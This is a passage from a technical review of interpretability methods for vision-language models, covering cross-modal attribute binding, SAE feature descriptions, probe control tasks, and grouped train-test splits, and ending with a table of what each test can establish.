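Their remedy, LABCLIP, multiplies every text embedding t by a learned matrix A before comparing it with an image embedding x, so the similarity becomes x · (At). They trained A on captions with swapped attributes and left both encoders unchanged. A linear map can't restore information that an embedding has lost, so LABCLIP's success shows that CLIP's embeddings already contained the bindings, though not necessarily along directions that images and text shared. When trained on COCO, LABCLIP also ranked the right match first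 for 41% of COCO queries, up from 30%, but it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary object classification.

The researchers also compared the weights of the image and text probes. The cosine between them was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets, and rose to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65 after they applied A. The low values suggest, but don't prove, that images and text encode binding along different directions. Haufe and colleagues' work on filters and patterns implies that two probes can have different weights because they suppress different kinds of noise, even if the signal has the same direction.

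The modality test could easily miss cases where images and captions don't share directions, because it doesn't measure whether a caption's position along the image probe's direction is related to the cube's colour.

### Comparing descriptions of one feature

Cross-modal transfer needs a concept to test, but nobody knows in advance what thousands of SAE features represent. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, instead had language models describe each feature twice, once from images and once from text. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative model that processes image patches and text tokens in the same layers. Their method has four steps:

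1. Collect the images and texts that best represent the feature, and hide everything except the parts that activate it and their immediate surroundings. For images, the ranking favours activations that cover a coherent region.
2. Have a vision-language model describe what is visible in each image.
3. Have a larger language model summarise the image descriptions as one concept and the text excerpts as another.
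4. Have the same language model score whether the two concepts agree. Any score above zero counts as consistent.

They compared an ordinary SAE with a structured one, whose training encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of an image. The last column below is the product of the two rates and gives the share of all described features that are both multimodal and consistent. In each cell, the ordinary SAE comes first:

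| Layer | Active for both modalities | Consistent, among those | Both, among all described features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

About two thirds of the features that activated for both modalities had descriptions that didn't match. Some resembled the imagined feature for dogs and buses. One feature in the structured SAE activated for pictures of pugs and for the word "umpire", and another for pictures of city skylines and for text about Pomeranian dogs.

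Liao and colleagues present the higher consistency rates as an improvement in alignment between the modalities. A larger share of multimodal features is consistent in the structured SAE, but it has many fewer multimodal features in layers 10 to 20. In those three layers, consistent multimodal features became a smaller share of all described features.

All these rates depend on machine-written descriptions. When the researchers skipped step 2 and had one vision-language model summarise the images directly, it produced a usable description for only 66.4% of features in layer 5, against about 99% with the full method. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the direct summary of the images was "no common characteristic", while the full method gave "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". Both methods summarised the text as "Big Ben", so the same feature could count as consistent or not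 depending on the method.

A high rate of usable descriptions doesn't show that the descriptions are correct. Each is based on a feature's most representative inputs and may not fit inputs that activate the feature more weakly. The text excerpts came from captions that a vision-language model wrote for the images, so they may not represent the text that people write. Researchers could test a description by using it to predict which new inputs activate the feature. They could also score image and text descriptions taken from different features to measure how often the language model finds agreement by chance.

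### Controls for trained probes

A trained probe can succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading information that the embeddings encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could simply learn that "walk" goes with "verb", without using anything about grammar. To build the control task, assign a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, label each occurrence accordingly, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. Then

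selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with low selectivity could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that, on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate what the probe learns. A probe that worked by prompting a language model scored 74.5% on the control task, which uses random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe tested, although other evidence suggested otherwise. Random labels may not be independent of the embeddings, because an embedding that identifies the word also lets a probe look up the word's label.

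The control should match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that might rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so it shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The equivalent here is to shuffle the "dog" labels separately within photographs and within captions. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs and captions, and half the photographs but only a tenth of the captions involve dogs. A feature that detects only photographs then has an AUC of 0.74 for "dog". It would keep this score after the shuffle, which would show that the score comes from modality rather than from dogs.

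Control tasks are much less necessary for a fixed SAE feature than for a linear probe. With 512 coordinates and a constant, a linear probe can typically reproduce any labelling of 513 embeddings and half of all possible labellings of 1,026. A threshold on a fixed direction can produce only 2,052 of the 2^1026 possible labellings of the larger set, far too few to fit random labels. Choosing the best of many features brings back the risk of fitting labels by chance. With 100 inputs about dogs and 100 others, the best of 4,096 independent features would typically reach an accuracy of about 0.65 even if none were related to dogs. Testing the chosen feature on new inputs solves this problem.

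Test inputs must also be unrelated to the training inputs. Because each COCO photograph has several captions, a random split puts captions of the same photograph in both the training and the test set. A probe can then score well by recognising the photograph. A grouped split avoids this by keeping each photograph and all its captions in the same set. Koishigarina and colleagues similarly kept each combination of object and attribute in a single part of the data.

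The choice of train-test split can greatly change the measured accuracy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, trained small neural networks to sort image-text inputs into benign, explicitly toxic and implicitly toxic. On LlavaGuard, a model that checks images for unsafe content, accuracy fell from 91.3% with a random split to 33.4% when whole groups were held out. Guessing among three equally common classes would give 33.3%. The training sets were almost the same size (178,682 and 177,588 examples), so having less data can't explain the drop.

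A second probe on LlavaGuard took as input the model's internal state for the image and text together, minus its states for each alone. It scored 98.3% with the random split and 98.4% with the grouped one, so the held-out groups were not simply harder. This suggests that the probe that failed had learned something specific to its training groups.

Passing a grouped split doesn't show that a probe uses both modalities. On Qwen3.5, another vision-language model, a probe scored 87.7% and 88.2% on the two splits. But when Park and colleagues removed the images from the implicitly toxic inputs, the average probability the probe gave to the correct class only rose from 0.812 to 0.824, so the probe was apparently relying on the text.

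### What each test can establish

The table includes two tests from earlier experiments, co-activation on matched pairs (part of the bridge score) and the deletion of features:

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Modality accuracy near 0.5 | No single threshold on the feature separates images from text well | Whether the feature has any content, and whether it is the same in both modalities |
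| Separate probes for images and text | The embeddings of each modality contain the information | Whether both encode it along the same direction |
| Transfer with an unchanged threshold | One direction and threshold predict the concept in both modalities | Whether the direction represents the concept or something that accompanies it, such as grass with dogs |
| Transfer by ranking | One direction orders inputs by the concept in both modalities | The same, and whether a single threshold would work for both |
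| Choosing between correct and swapped captions | The model's similarity score uses the information across modalities | Which features carry it |
| Agreement between descriptions | A language model finds a common theme in the feature's most representative images and texts | Whether the descriptions are correct and cover weaker activations |
| Co-activation on matched pairs | An image feature and a text feature tend to activate for the same pairs | Whether they mean the same thing or merely occur together |
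| Deleting features | Performance on a task depends on the deleted features | What the features mean |
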